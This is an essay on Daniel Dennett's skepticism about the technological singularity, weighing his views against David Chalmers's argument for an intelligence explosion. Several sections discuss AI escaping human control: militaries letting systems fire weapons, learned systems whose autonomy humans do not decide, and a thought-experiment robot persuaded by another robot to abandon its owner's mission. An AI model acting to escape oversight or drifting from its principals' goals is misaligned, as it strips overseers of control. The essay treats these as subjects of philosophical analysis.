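# Daniel Dennett's skepticism about the technological singularity, and how it has aged

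## What the singularity is, and what Dennett meant by the intentional stance

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses human intelligence and keeps improving itself. People who take the idea seriously disagree about when it might come and whether humanity would survive it. In 2015 the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) called it an urban legend and said that alarm about it distracted people from a more pressing problem. Unlike other philosophical doubters such as John Searle, who hold that a machine could copy human behavior and still have no mind, Dennett had argued since 1971 that it makes good sense to speak of a computer's beliefs and desires.

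### Good's argument

The basic case for a singularity comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that people would never need to invent anything again, provided that the first machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

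Good borrowed an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes". He warned that this value could be positive or negative, since the machine might save the human race or make it redundant.

Good also answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no reason to build a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good conceded that a machine of ordinary ability would not be worth the money, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would then buy an ultraintelligent one. He gave no argument for this step from a machine as clever as a person to a much cleverer one. It is the least supported part of his case, and later defenders have put most of their work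 into it.

### Chalmers's version

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" later, in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it with a 2005 book, according to the philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010). Some people use it loosely for any technical change so fast that nobody can foresee the consequences. In the strictest use, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers acknowledged that physics rules out the infinity, but he saw no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.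 He used the word for Good's explosion, with or without a runaway increase in speed.

Chalmers rebuilt the argument from separate premises, so that an opponent would have to say which of them fails. He used three symbols. "AI" stands for a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

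1. Equivalence premise: absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Extension premise: absent defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ soon after.
3. Amplification premise: absent defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after.
4. Conclusion: absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers's time scales are deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" covers the total time for all the steps. Most advocates had predicted earlier dates. Good expected his machine by 2000, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one half.

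A "defeater", in his usage, is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. Situational defeaters are unfavorable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Motivational defeaters are matters of will. People might not want to build AI+, governments might forbid it, or an AI+ might decide that a successor would not serve its interests. If the definition covered anything that prevents a singularity, the conclusion would amount to little more than the claim that superintelligence will come unless something stops it. Because the definition covers only obstacles to using an existing capacity, a critic who thinks humans are not clever enough to build AI has to deny a premise rather than cite a defeater.

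Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, but far from certain. When he discussed a possible government ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try one because it would fear that a foreign power would reach the singularity first.

He gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it in enough detail to reproduce its behavior, and that such a simulation would be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. For the extension premise, he relied on what he called extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent results. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but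 is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Programming and machine learning are extendible, so a team that built AI with either could expect to improve on it soon.

The amplification premise makes Good's reasoning explicit. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its maker AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If each system in the series can make a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, then enough steps will carry the series past any given level, including AI++. The argument requires every system to be able to do this. Chalmers called the underlying assumption a proportionality thesis, meaning that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. But returns might diminish. If a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then to 2.5 percent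 and so on, the infinite series raises intelligence by only a little more than a fifth.

Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument. He answered that small differences in ability can have very large effects on design. Alan Turing, he suggested, was not so far above the average person, yet he designed the computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. The example is suggestive at best, because it compares two points within the human range and the premise concerns what happens above it.

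For the purposes of the argument, Chalmers also measured intelligence wholly by behavior, meaning what a system does and is disposed to do, a stipulation that matters a good deal for Dennett. He did this to set aside critics such as Searle. A machine with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it understood or felt anything, so even proof that it had no inner life would not undermine the conclusion. He also showed that the argument doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. It needs only some ability, such as programming skill, that helps a system build successors with more of the same ability, and a link between that ability and others that people care about.

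Dennett wrote one of the 26 published commentaries on this argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers classed three contributors as "mildly skeptical": Dennett, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Jesse Prinz. They played down the singularity without quite saying that it would not happen.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett studied at Harvard and Oxford and spent most of his career at Tufts University in Massachusetts, where he co-directed the Center for Cognitive Studies. His books for general readers include *Consciousness Explained* (1991) and *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He saw two main problems in the philosophy of mind: content, or what makes a mental state be about something, and consciousness. In his *overview of my work in philosophy* (2010), he noted that many philosophers, perhaps most, consider consciousness the more basic of the two. Dennett instead developed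 a theory of content first and based his account of consciousness on it, so he could discuss what a machine believes without first settling whether it feels anything.

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) began his theory of content by imagining a person playing chess against a computer and asking how she might predict its next move. She has three strategies, which he called stances.

From the physical stance, she would work from the laws of nature and the actual state of the hardware, tracing the energy of her input through every component until the machine typed its reply on paper. Dennett thought this was possible in principle but not worth attempting, because the number of variables would overwhelm any calculator. People usually reserve the physical stance for breakdowns that one obvious fact can explain, such as a computer that won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

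The design stance lets her ignore what the machine is made of. If she knows the program and assumes that each part does its job, she can follow the instructions to predict the move, at any level of detail from large strategy-generating units down to single transistors. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives a more everyday example. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The method fails when the clock malfunctions, so predicting what it will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires going back to physics.

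From the intentional stance, she stops thinking about the program too and treats the computer as a rational opponent. She credits it with goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defense) and information about the board, and works out the best move for a player with those goals and that information. She may also consider what the computer has learned about her, for example that she cannot see four moves ahead. As in the design stance, she assumes that the machine works as its makers designed it, but she now also assumes that they designed it well.

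Dennett acknowledged that the extra assumption makes the intentional stance the riskiest of the three. The prediction goes wrong if the program has a weakness, if no single move is best, or if the human player is too weak to find the move the computer will find. He recommended the stance because the other two were no longer practical. By 1971, he wrote, the best chess programs had already become too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. A player who doesn't want to "accept its checkmates," as Dennett put it, has to ask what the machine is trying to do.

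The same approach works for animals. Anyone can predict that a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go to the cheese, without knowing anything about mouse brains. Natural selection gives us reason to assume that animals are well designed, as the work of programmers does for chess computers. Dennett called anything whose behavior people can reliably predict in this way an intentional system. As a technical term, "intentional" refers to the way beliefs and desires are about things, and has little to do with doing something on purpose.

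### Does the computer really believe anything?

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that people can explain and predict what intentional systems do by ascribing beliefs to them, not that the systems really have beliefs. He therefore called it "misplaced" to object that a chess computer only behaves as if it had beliefs. Someone playing against the computer who prefers to speak of "belief-analogues" or "information complexes" will do the same calculation and expect the same move.

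Ten years later, in *True Believers*, he went further and argued that any system whose behavior the strategy predicts reliably, and in great quantity, is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer." His examples included people, clams, thermostats and the chess computer. The computer will not take your knight, he wrote, because it knows that it would then lose a rook and does not want to. He held that belief is perfectly objective, but that only someone using the strategy can see it. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces the passage where he explains how both can be true. Dennett imagined a Martian who knows all of physics but has no notion of beliefs or desires. The Martian could compute every movement in a human town, but would still marvel when an ordinary person's simple prediction came true. It would miss the patterns in human affairs that persist however much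 the physical details vary.

Dennett's willingness to attribute beliefs and desires to machines had limits from the start, and they bear on what he later said about AI. He called a chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial" because the computer is a machine for playing chess, "which no man or animal is". He also denied that the intentional stance explains intelligence. Saying that the computer moved its rook because it wanted to save the piece takes intelligence for granted, which he called taking out a loan. The theorist has to repay the loan by describing parts that do the job without being intelligent themselves. He thought AI research consists largely of this work, since the researcher begins with a problem stated in terms of information and decisions and ends with a design.

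### The question of 2015

Dennett's best-known statement on the singularity was his answer to a question from Edge, a website founded by John Brockman. Each year Brockman put one question to a large circle of scientists and writers. For 2015 he asked what they thought about machines that think, and 192 people contributed answers (The Marginalian, 2015).

The subject was in the news. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*. As the Oxford Martin School (2014) summarized its thesis, the fate of many animal species now depends more on humans than on the animals, and the fate of humanity would depend in the same way on a superintelligent machine, except that humans get to make the first move. On December 2 of that year the physicist Stephen Hawking gave a television interview, which the computer scientist J. Mark Bishop later quoted. Hawking said that AI,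 once humans had developed it, "would take off on its own" and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate. Brockman's prompt, which MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015) reprinted, mentioned Bostrom by name and quoted Hawking's remark that full AI could "spell the end of the human race". (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research group concerned with smarter-than-human AI.)

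The replies in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) varied widely. The physicist Freeman Dyson did not believe that thinking machines existed or were likely to exist in the foreseeable future. The founders of the AI company DeepMind expected the remaining problems to take a generation of talented researchers, and wanted people to think seriously about safety in the meantime. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan accepted that all-powerful machines might one day be a worry, but they were more worried about people handing machines decisions that the machines aren't intelligent enough to make.

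Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, took much the same line, with more scorn for the singularity. He described the AI of the day as "not a humanoid robot at all but a mindless slave". The phrase is surprising from him, because he had credited a chess program with knowledge and wants, and a thermostat with beliefs, and the systems of 2015 could do much more than either. He now based his verdict on the system's insides, which he called "bizarrely truncated", although his definition of an intentional system had deliberately left the insides out. Chalmers's argument leaves them out too, so a machine could be mindless in some inner sense and still design its successor. Dennett could defend the phrase with his old remark about "pinched and artificial" rationality, by arguing that a system might have beliefs and goals, but too few of them, and all tied to too narrow a task, to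 deserve the word "mind". That defense works well for a chess computer but gets weaker with every new task a machine learns to do.

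## The claim that the singularity is an urban legend

Dennett gave the singularity only the first paragraph of his 2015 essay. He called it an urban legend and said that alarm about it distracts people from a nearer disaster, handing control of civilization to machines that cannot think. He argued that each step toward that disaster makes sense on its own. People already rely on pocket calculators and satellite navigation, and a doctor who overrules a more reliable diagnostic machine will risk a malpractice suit. Dennett thought people misjudge such systems because they have lost track of a distinction early researchers drew between engineering useful programs and simulating human thought, and so imagine a humanlike agent inside every impressive black box. He saw nothing wrong with giving machines the drudgery of thought, so long as people don't deceive themselves about what the machines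 understand or let their own skills atrophy. He thought dependence on the Internet had already gone so far that a crash could destroy society in a few days. He concluded that the real danger is "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence."

### Why the story spreads

Dennett defined the singularity as the moment when AI surpasses its creators in intelligence and takes over the world. He called it a meme, an idea that spreads as people copy it from one another, and compared it to an urban legend. He described an urban legend as combining "a certain scientific plausibility", enough for a listener to grant that it could happen in principle, with a punch line that gives a delicious shudder, in this case rule by robots. His comic example was the tale that anyone who sneezes, belches and farts at the same moment will die. He thought people might have taken the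 singularity for a parody after decades of hype about AI, but it won "a few illustrious converts", among them Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and David Chalmers, and became hard not to take seriously.

He didn't set this out in steps, but the reasoning seems to be:

1. A story that combines scientific plausibility with a thrilling punch line will spread whether or not it is true.
2. The story of the singularity combines the two.
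3. So the number and fame of its believers are no evidence that it is true.

A little probability theory shows how far this goes. Let T stand for the story's being true and S for its spreading widely. By Bayes's rule, the odds on T after learning S are

P(T | S) / P(not T | S) = [P(S | T) / P(S | not T)] × [P(T) / P(not T)].

The first premise means that the fraction in the first brackets equals 1, because the story would spread just as well whether or not it were true, so the odds don't change. Someone who gave the singularity one chance in ten, or nine in ten, before hearing how many famous people believed in it should give it the same chance afterward. The argument can remove a bad reason for believing in the singularity without giving any reason to disbelieve in it. Inferring that a belief is false from how people came to hold it is known as the genetic fallacy.

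Some plausible, thrilling stories are true. An asteroid did kill off most of the large animals on Earth 66 million years ago. Dennett's own warning that society could collapse within days of an Internet crash is also plausible and thrilling, and he obviously didn't want readers to dismiss it for that reason.

Chalmers's papers give some support to the idea that the singularity spread as a meme. In 2010 he wrote that academics had largely ignored Good's article, and that later discussion took place mostly in Internet forums, popular media, books and workshops. In his 2012 reply to commentators, he recalled that as a graduate student in the early 1990s he felt, like many others, that he had thought of the intelligence explosion himself. He had probably picked it up elsewhere, since he already knew the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which discusses it. Someone who had absorbed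 a successful meme might feel this way, but people would report the same experience if the inference were easy enough for many of them to make unaided.

The debunking also works less well against Chalmers than against someone who heard the story secondhand, because Chalmers published his premises and a skeptic can check them without caring how he came to believe the conclusion. He concluded that there will be superintelligence, or AI++, absent defeaters. He left open whether that would be good or bad, so his conclusion doesn't include Dennett's punch line about rule by robots. The possible results he listed included a cure for all known diseases, an end to poverty and the end of the human race. A reader may find rule by robots ridiculous and still have to find a fault in the argument for AI++.

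### The exchange of 2012

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* invited Dennett to comment on Chalmers's article on the singularity, but *The Mystery of David Chalmers* (Dennett, 2012) is mostly about something else. The issue's guest editor, Awret (2012), reports in his *Introduction* that Dennett set the singularity aside to dispute Chalmers's view that consciousness is a further fact beyond the physical ones. *Dualism (5)* (Goebel, 2024) quotes Dennett as saying that the article "did not change my mind" and that thinking about the singularity is "a singularly imprudent pastime", because he regarded dependence on the Internet as a much more serious threat.

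In his reply, Chalmers found only one concrete objection in the commentary. Dennett had argued that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centered that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still be enormously significant. He added that the argument might work equally well with a measure that humans did not devise. Either way, he wrote, Dennett had given no reason to deny any of the argument's premises.

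Chalmers had met this objection before. A critic who heard him lecture complained on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that intelligence is notoriously hard to define and harder to measure, although the argument needs a measure to tell AI from AI+ and AI++. Chalmers had answered that he needed only some quantity "G", linked to a set of cognitive abilities, and had admitted that the notion required more work. The critic was unimpressed because Chalmers had not specified the quantity, the abilities or the link.

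Chalmers did some of that work in the 2010 article. Let G be any ability that can be compared between systems, and let G′ be the highest level of G that a given system could build into another. The argument assumes that people can build something with more G than they have, and that from there on every gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in G′. Suppose the first such machine has 1.1 times the G of its makers. It can then build a successor with at least 1.1 times its own G, the successor can do the same, and 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. A third assumption connects G with some ability H that people care about, so that a high enough G guarantees any given level of H. For example, G might be skill at programming and H some kind of reasoning.

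This answers much of Dennett's worry, because human self-regard has much less bearing on whether a program works than on whether its author is intelligent. I think two difficulties remain, and Chalmers himself supplied the material for both.

 

Chalmers granted that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He avoided this problem by allowing only measures that agree well enough with people's intuitive sense of intelligence, which is the kind of human standard that Dennett distrusted. Chalmers also acknowledged what he called a correlation obstacle. Human abilities tend to go together, so a single score can be informative about a person, but they might not go together in machines. Programming skill might explode while the ability to wage war or solve social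 problems did not improve. Dennett's remark could have grown into an argument of that kind, but nothing in Chalmers's reply suggests that Dennett developed it.

Other contributors did challenge the premises. According to Awret, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denied that the brain is computational, which would undercut the case for human-level AI. The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued that none of the methods Chalmers proposed for getting from AI to AI+ is sure to be extendible. Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, thought that designing a machine that designs as well as its maker is much harder than Chalmers imagined, and expected diminishing returns.

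### Possible in principle, like a bridge across the Atlantic

Dennett could not argue as Greenfield did, because he had always held that the brain is a machine. He said so in a debate with Chalmers on March 9, 2019, before more than 1,200 people in Brooklyn. Brockman (2019) published the transcript as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* Dennett began by saying that he disagreed with almost nothing in Chalmers's opening statement. He said conscious AI is possible because people are conscious and people are "robots made of robots made of robots", with no secret ingredients. Somebody could in principle make them out of other materials. He also dismissed Searle's best-known argument against thinking machines as a defective thought experiment.

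"But we're not going to see it," Dennett added. He said that philosophers love to discuss what is possible, but many possible things will never happen. Engineers could build a bridge across the Atlantic, for example, but he thought nobody would, even in a thousand years, because it would be foolish and cost too much. He thought the same of many imagined AI projects, and expected some to create more problems than they solved.

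Dennett had used this kind of argument before. In *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*, he complained that people had argued about robot consciousness only in the "factually impoverished arena" of what is possible in principle. He was then on a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that was setting out to build a humanoid robot called Cog. In an interview with Big Think, he imagined a robotic bird that would weigh three or four ounces, catch flies and land on a twig. He thought such a bird was possible in principle but would cost far more than sending people to the moon.

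In Chalmers's terms, Dennett's bridge example is an argument about defeaters. Lack of money is a situational defeater, and unwillingness to do something foolish is a motivational one. Chalmers noted that the line between a shortage of resources and a lack of capacity is blurry, so a sufficiently extreme cost might count against a premise instead. Every premise of Chalmers's argument carries the qualification "absent defeaters", so the argument could be right even if Dennett is right about the bridge. They would then disagree only about how likely the defeaters are, and Chalmers had already named motivational defeaters as the most likely kind.

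The comparison has a weakness, however. Somebody would have to decide to pay for a whole bridge across the Atlantic, because half of one is useless. An AI that is only halfway to human level may still be worth a great deal, and its builders can use the income from each version to pay for the next. Dennett had described this kind of process in 2015, when he wrote that every step in the surrender of control makes good local sense and is "an offer you can't refuse". If people can drift into dependence on machines without anyone choosing the final result, they might drift into building more capable and independent machines in the same way. The expected return on a bridge is also modest, whereas Good had valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times the worth of Keynes.

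### Orders of magnitude

In the last chapter of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett also argued that a singularity is possible in principle, but that the task is "orders of magnitude larger and more difficult" than its cheerleaders claimed. He was not worried about a race of superintelligent agents destined to enslave humanity, and thought other, less dramatic dangers were much more likely. Maden (2024) quotes the chapter at some length in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*

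Dennett used Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as his benchmark. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, an article adapted from his chapter in Brockman's book *Possible Minds*, Dennett (2019) called the victory a genuine triumph, but one made possible by the game's formulaic rules, and the organizers had revised even those so that Watson could compete. The system had taken many person-centuries of design work and used thousands of times more energy than a human brain. He compared it to a cerebellum or an amygdala, a specialized part that might support a mind without being one. He wrote that turning Watson into a many-sided agent would be like turning a hand calculator into Watson.

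A few weeks later, in the debate, Dennett asked himself what percentage of an intelligent, conscious AI Watson amounted to, and answered "a fraction of one percent". He said that making Watson an autonomous agent would take many more person-centuries, and that nobody knew how to do it.

This bears on the words "before long" in the equivalence premise. Chalmers had allowed centuries, but a thousand people can do ten person-centuries of work in a year. Suppose, for illustration, that Watson took ten person-centuries and was half a percent of the whole job. If effort rose in proportion, the whole job would take 2,000 person-centuries, which 10,000 engineers could supply in twenty years. Dennett would have rejected the assumption of proportion, since his comparison with the hand calculator suggests that the missing part is different in kind from the part already built. Chalmers held a similar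 view. He had written in 2010 that the main bottleneck was software and that no one had come near to finding the right algorithms. In the debate he said that human-level AI would not arrive within twenty years but might arrive this century, so the two men's expectations were not far apart.

Chalmers questioned whether Watson was a good yardstick. He described it as an exercise in knowledge engineering, which gives a system a huge database and good ways of retrieving and applying its contents. By 2019 IBM was using the name for forty or fifty different products. Researchers were instead excited about machine learning, in which a system improves by training. DeepMind's AlphaZero had reached superhuman play guided by little more than the reinforcement of winning and losing. An estimate based on the labor that went into Watson is therefore a poor guide to a method that replaces much of that labor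 with training. It also doesn't undermine the extension premise, because Chalmers had never expected direct programming to be the successful route.

Dennett came closest to denying a premise after Chalmers told an audience member that people might one day upload their minds to computers. Dennett said that the brain has 86 billion neurons, and that the even more numerous glial cells and astrocytes around them may play an important part in thinking. If so, neuroscientists have been studying the telephone system and leaving out the people who talk on it. This counts against Chalmers's emulation argument, which requires that people will soon be able to simulate a brain. Chalmers had answered a similar objection in 2012 with what he called seat-of-the-pants estimates. He expected simulations of individual cells, their connections and their plasticity by the end of this century, and allowed another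 century for the rest of the brain's internal structure and a third for the body and its environment. Dennett's point might lengthen that timetable, but he gave no reason to think that the brain's complexity is endless. The emulation argument is also only one of two, and machines that learn need not copy the brain at all.

### Smart tools and artificial colleagues

Dennett saw no need for artificial agents, even if people could build them. "There is a surfeit of natural conscious agents," he wrote, enough for any task that calls for one. He wanted machines more like oracles, with no conscience, no fear of death and no loves or hates to distract them. His slogan in the debate was that we want smart tools, not artificial colleagues. He used "colleague" to mean someone who can be a co-author and take moral responsibility for a decision, and he thought AI was nowhere near that.

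Dennett had a further reason for doubting that AI should ever get there. He once challenged students in a seminar at Tufts to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. Even a robot that could understand the clauses and hold a pen would fail, because a promise is credible only if whoever makes it has something to lose by breaking it. Dennett compared robots to Superman, since they would be too invulnerable to make such a promise. Locking a robot up would barely inconvenience it, and dismantling it would not kill it as long as somebody kept a copy of its software. He said that if people could likewise back themselves up on Friday, they could dive off a bridge on Saturday for the thrill and be back on Sunday with no memory of it.

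In Big Think's *AI is evolving on its own. Does that make it dangerous?* he also called it a "very dubious assumption" that the way to more intelligent AI is to make AI more human. He may be right, but this supports Chalmers's argument as much as Dennett's. If intelligence doesn't depend on fear, love or a conscience, a machine may become superintelligent without them, and leaving them out won't prevent it.

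The remark about a surplus of people resembles B. V. Bowden's 1962 objection that it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good's answer applies to both. Agents with human abilities are plentiful, but an intelligence explosion would produce agents with abilities far beyond those, and no such agents exist. Like the Atlantic bridge, the surplus argument supports a motivational defeater, but it covers only machines that would do what people already do well enough.

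Dennett's argument also concerns conscious agents, which the case for a singularity doesn't require. During the debate, Brockman read out a question on this point from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell wrote that Dennett seemed to divide AI into conscious entities and tools, and asked whether there might be programs in between that pursue explicit goals in the real world, with any degree of competence, without being conscious. Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems can exist that are not conscious in any interesting way. He said they would lack the ability to examine their own inner states, and then to examine that examination, indefinitely. This answer considerably weakens his comparison of Watson with a conscious AI, because Watson may be a tiny fraction of a conscious mind but a larger fraction of a system that could design its successor.

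### Who takes the human out of the loop?

Chalmers called Dennett's proposal "a beautiful vision" but doubted that it was realistic. He compared it to Google Maps, which shows a driver the route and leaves the driving to the person. A superintelligent adviser might likewise tell people how to reach Mars or win a war and let them decide whether to do it. But navigation software had already gone further. Tesla's cars at first only displayed routes. Then the company added an autopilot button that made the car follow the route itself, steering and changing freeways, though not yet on city streets.

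Chalmers expected the same thing wherever speed brings an advantage. An army might begin with a system that helps soldiers identify targets. Once the system is much faster and better at this than they are, and a serious international conflict is under way, the army will find it hard not to let the system fire the weapons. People in finance and science would also be slow compared with the machines, and would have strong incentives to let the machines pursue a goal directly. Chalmers thought this would happen whether technology companies, governments or the military were in charge, even if no one had bad intentions.

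In 2010 Chalmers considered AI that answers questions and has no goals of its own, and called the approach "unstable in the long run". He thought there might be a case for building such systems first, but that somebody would eventually build machines with minds like ours, if only by emulating brains, and people would then have to deal with autonomous AI. The argument from incentives is a reason to expect this sooner, because companies and armies would want to turn the tools themselves into agents.

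Dennett first responded by asking how much autonomy people want. He said that autonomy is synonymous with free will, and that few people want a car that has it. He cited a *Dilbert* cartoon in which a self-driving car asks its owner to call it Carl, because "self-driving car" is its slave name. But he conceded in the same answer that if Chalmers was right that market pressures and cleverness would inevitably lead to genuinely autonomous AI, "then we're in for a very bad future indeed."

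Chalmers replied that safety depends on what systems can do. In his simpler sense, a system is autonomous if it has a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them, which requires neither free will nor consciousness. He seems to have had the stronger argument. Plenty of buyers want a car that gets them to work without help, even if nobody wants one that argues about its name, and their demand is enough to drive the process he described.

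Dennett then described two ways engineers could build autonomous AI. They could design an agent from the top down and install its goals, an approach he considered brittle and much harder than people suppose. Or they could let systems learn and evolve from the bottom up, but then "we will not be in control" and would not decide how much autonomy the systems had. The second way resembles what Chalmers expected, and its result resembles the loss of control that Dennett had made the punch line of the legend.

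So Dennett's confidence in 2019 depended on the difficulty of the task, which could delay the singularity, and on people choosing to build tools rather than agents. He said that keeping machines from becoming agents "will take some doing", and he called for political and legal innovations to mark and defend the difference. Chalmers was less hopeful about rules. He had attended a conference at Asilomar in California that agreed on 23 principles for AI, one of which was to avoid an arms race. In Brockman's transcript, he asked the audience whether anyone would hold back because of a regulation from a seminar if the United States and China were competing, perhaps in a military situation.

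## Whether a machine can have goals of its own

Dennett and Chalmers disagreed about whether anyone would build autonomous machines, but neither doubted that people could. Other skeptics do doubt it, because they think a machine has only the goals of its makers and users and so cannot turn against them. That would be the simplest reason to dismiss a takeover by machines, but Dennett could not use it because he had spent decades arguing that human goals also originate outside the people who have them.

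### Original and derived intentionality

An encyclopedia is about thousands of things, but only because people wrote it and read it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A computer that answers typed questions from the encyclopedia may seem to a naive user like somebody to talk to, but it is still a tool. A chess computer seems a little more independent, since it tries to beat its opponent, but one can say that this goal belongs to the programmers. On the view Dennett opposed, human thoughts are different in kind because they have original intentionality, which means that they are about things without getting their meaning from anyone else.

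Dennett thought this series of examples was persuasive without being an argument. It starts with simple tools, moves on to better ones, and leaves the impression that no artifact could be anything more than a tool. In a 1985 discussion with Jerry Fodor, another philosopher of mind, he discovered how many philosophers shared that impression. Dennett suggested starting with a very simple case of error, a vending machine that accepts a slug (a worthless metal disk) as a coin. Fodor answered that the case was irrelevant because Searle was right that such artifacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett had counted Fodor as an ally against Searle. He built his reply, published in 1987, on the vending machine and a second thought experiment, about a robot.

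### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett described an American soft-drink machine that goes into an internal state, which he called Q, whenever a customer puts in a quarter. The mechanism responds in the same way to anything of the right weight, size and material, so a slug can also put the machine into Q. People naturally say that Q means "this is a genuine quarter" and that the machine makes a mistake when it responds to a slug this way, but the response counts as a mistake only because the machine's owners want quarters.

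Suppose that someone ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as quarters, and standard vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, then Q now means "this is a genuine quarter-balboa", and an American quarter counts as a slug, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. If the machine had reached Panama by accident, Dennett thought, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa would have meant nothing, at least until somebody noticed that the machine was useful there.

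Fodor and Searle could accept all this, since they regarded talk of a vending machine's perceptions as a metaphor. Dennett disagreed with them by applying the same analysis to people. He imagined taking a man named Jones to a planet that has "schmorses" instead of horses, which look exactly like horses but belong to another species. When Jones sees one, he might believe wrongly that it is a horse, or rightly that it is a schmorse. Believers in original intentionality hold that one of these descriptions must be true, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett held that the answer depends on Jones's history and surroundings, as it does for the machine, and that if both interpretations fit equally well, no deeper fact makes one of them correct.

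### The robot and its sleeping owner

For the second thought experiment, Dennett asked the reader to imagine wanting to see the 25th century and climbing into a hibernation capsule set to wake you in 2401. A fixed installation could not move out of the way of a new freeway, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can look for energy and avoid danger. It may have to compete or form alliances with other robots on similar missions. Because you will be unconscious, it has to make its own plans and derive smaller goals from the main goal of keeping you safe. These goals could take it far away on projects that last a century, some of them mistaken. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission and serve that robot's instead.

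On the doctrine of original intentionality, the robot never really decides or plans anything, because all its purposes come from you. Dennett then asked readers to apply the same standard to themselves. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described living things as survival machines for their genes, which puts people in the robot's position. The argument runs:

1. If something gets its purposes by being designed to serve something else, its purposes are derived.
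2. The robot gets its purposes in this way.
3. So do human beings, because natural selection designed them to preserve their genes.
4. So human purposes are derived too.

Dennett accepted the conclusion and denied that anything has original intentionality. He did not conclude from this that people have no real purposes. People can learn to ignore what is good for their genes and decide for themselves what is worth living for. If derived purposes can drift that far from their source in people, a machine's purposes will not stay in line with its makers' merely because they were derived from them.

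An obvious objection is that neither genes nor natural selection has intentions, so people were not "designed" in the sense that the robot was. Dennett acknowledged that it looks embarrassing to derive real purposes from something that has purposes only figuratively. He answered that selection can favor a design for one reason rather than another without anything representing the reason. For example, it favored hearts because they pump blood, not because of the rhythm they make.

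The objection has some force, since premise 1 is much more plausible for designers who have purposes to pass on. But it does little to support the view that machines can't have goals. If a process without foresight could give people original intentionality, then a training process might give it to a machine. The philosopher Fred Dretske, one of Dennett's opponents, more or less granted this. He thought that an internal state acquires a function of its own when the system learns to use it, and he told Dennett that people could in principle build an artifact that acquired original intentionality, though not one that had it from the start. Fodor objected that this requires an arbitrary line between when a system is learning what a state means and when it can be wrong, and Dennett agreed with Fodor. But if Dretske was right, the best candidates for original intentionality are machines that learn,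 which now include nearly all the important ones.

In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled his surprise that philosophers were willing to dismiss the survival-machine argument of "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" as too radical, although the biology behind it was uncontroversial. The biology settles where human purposes came from, but not what such an origin implies. Premise 1 is a philosophical claim about that implication, and a critic would have to dispute it.

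### Searle on malice, Noë on borrowed intentions

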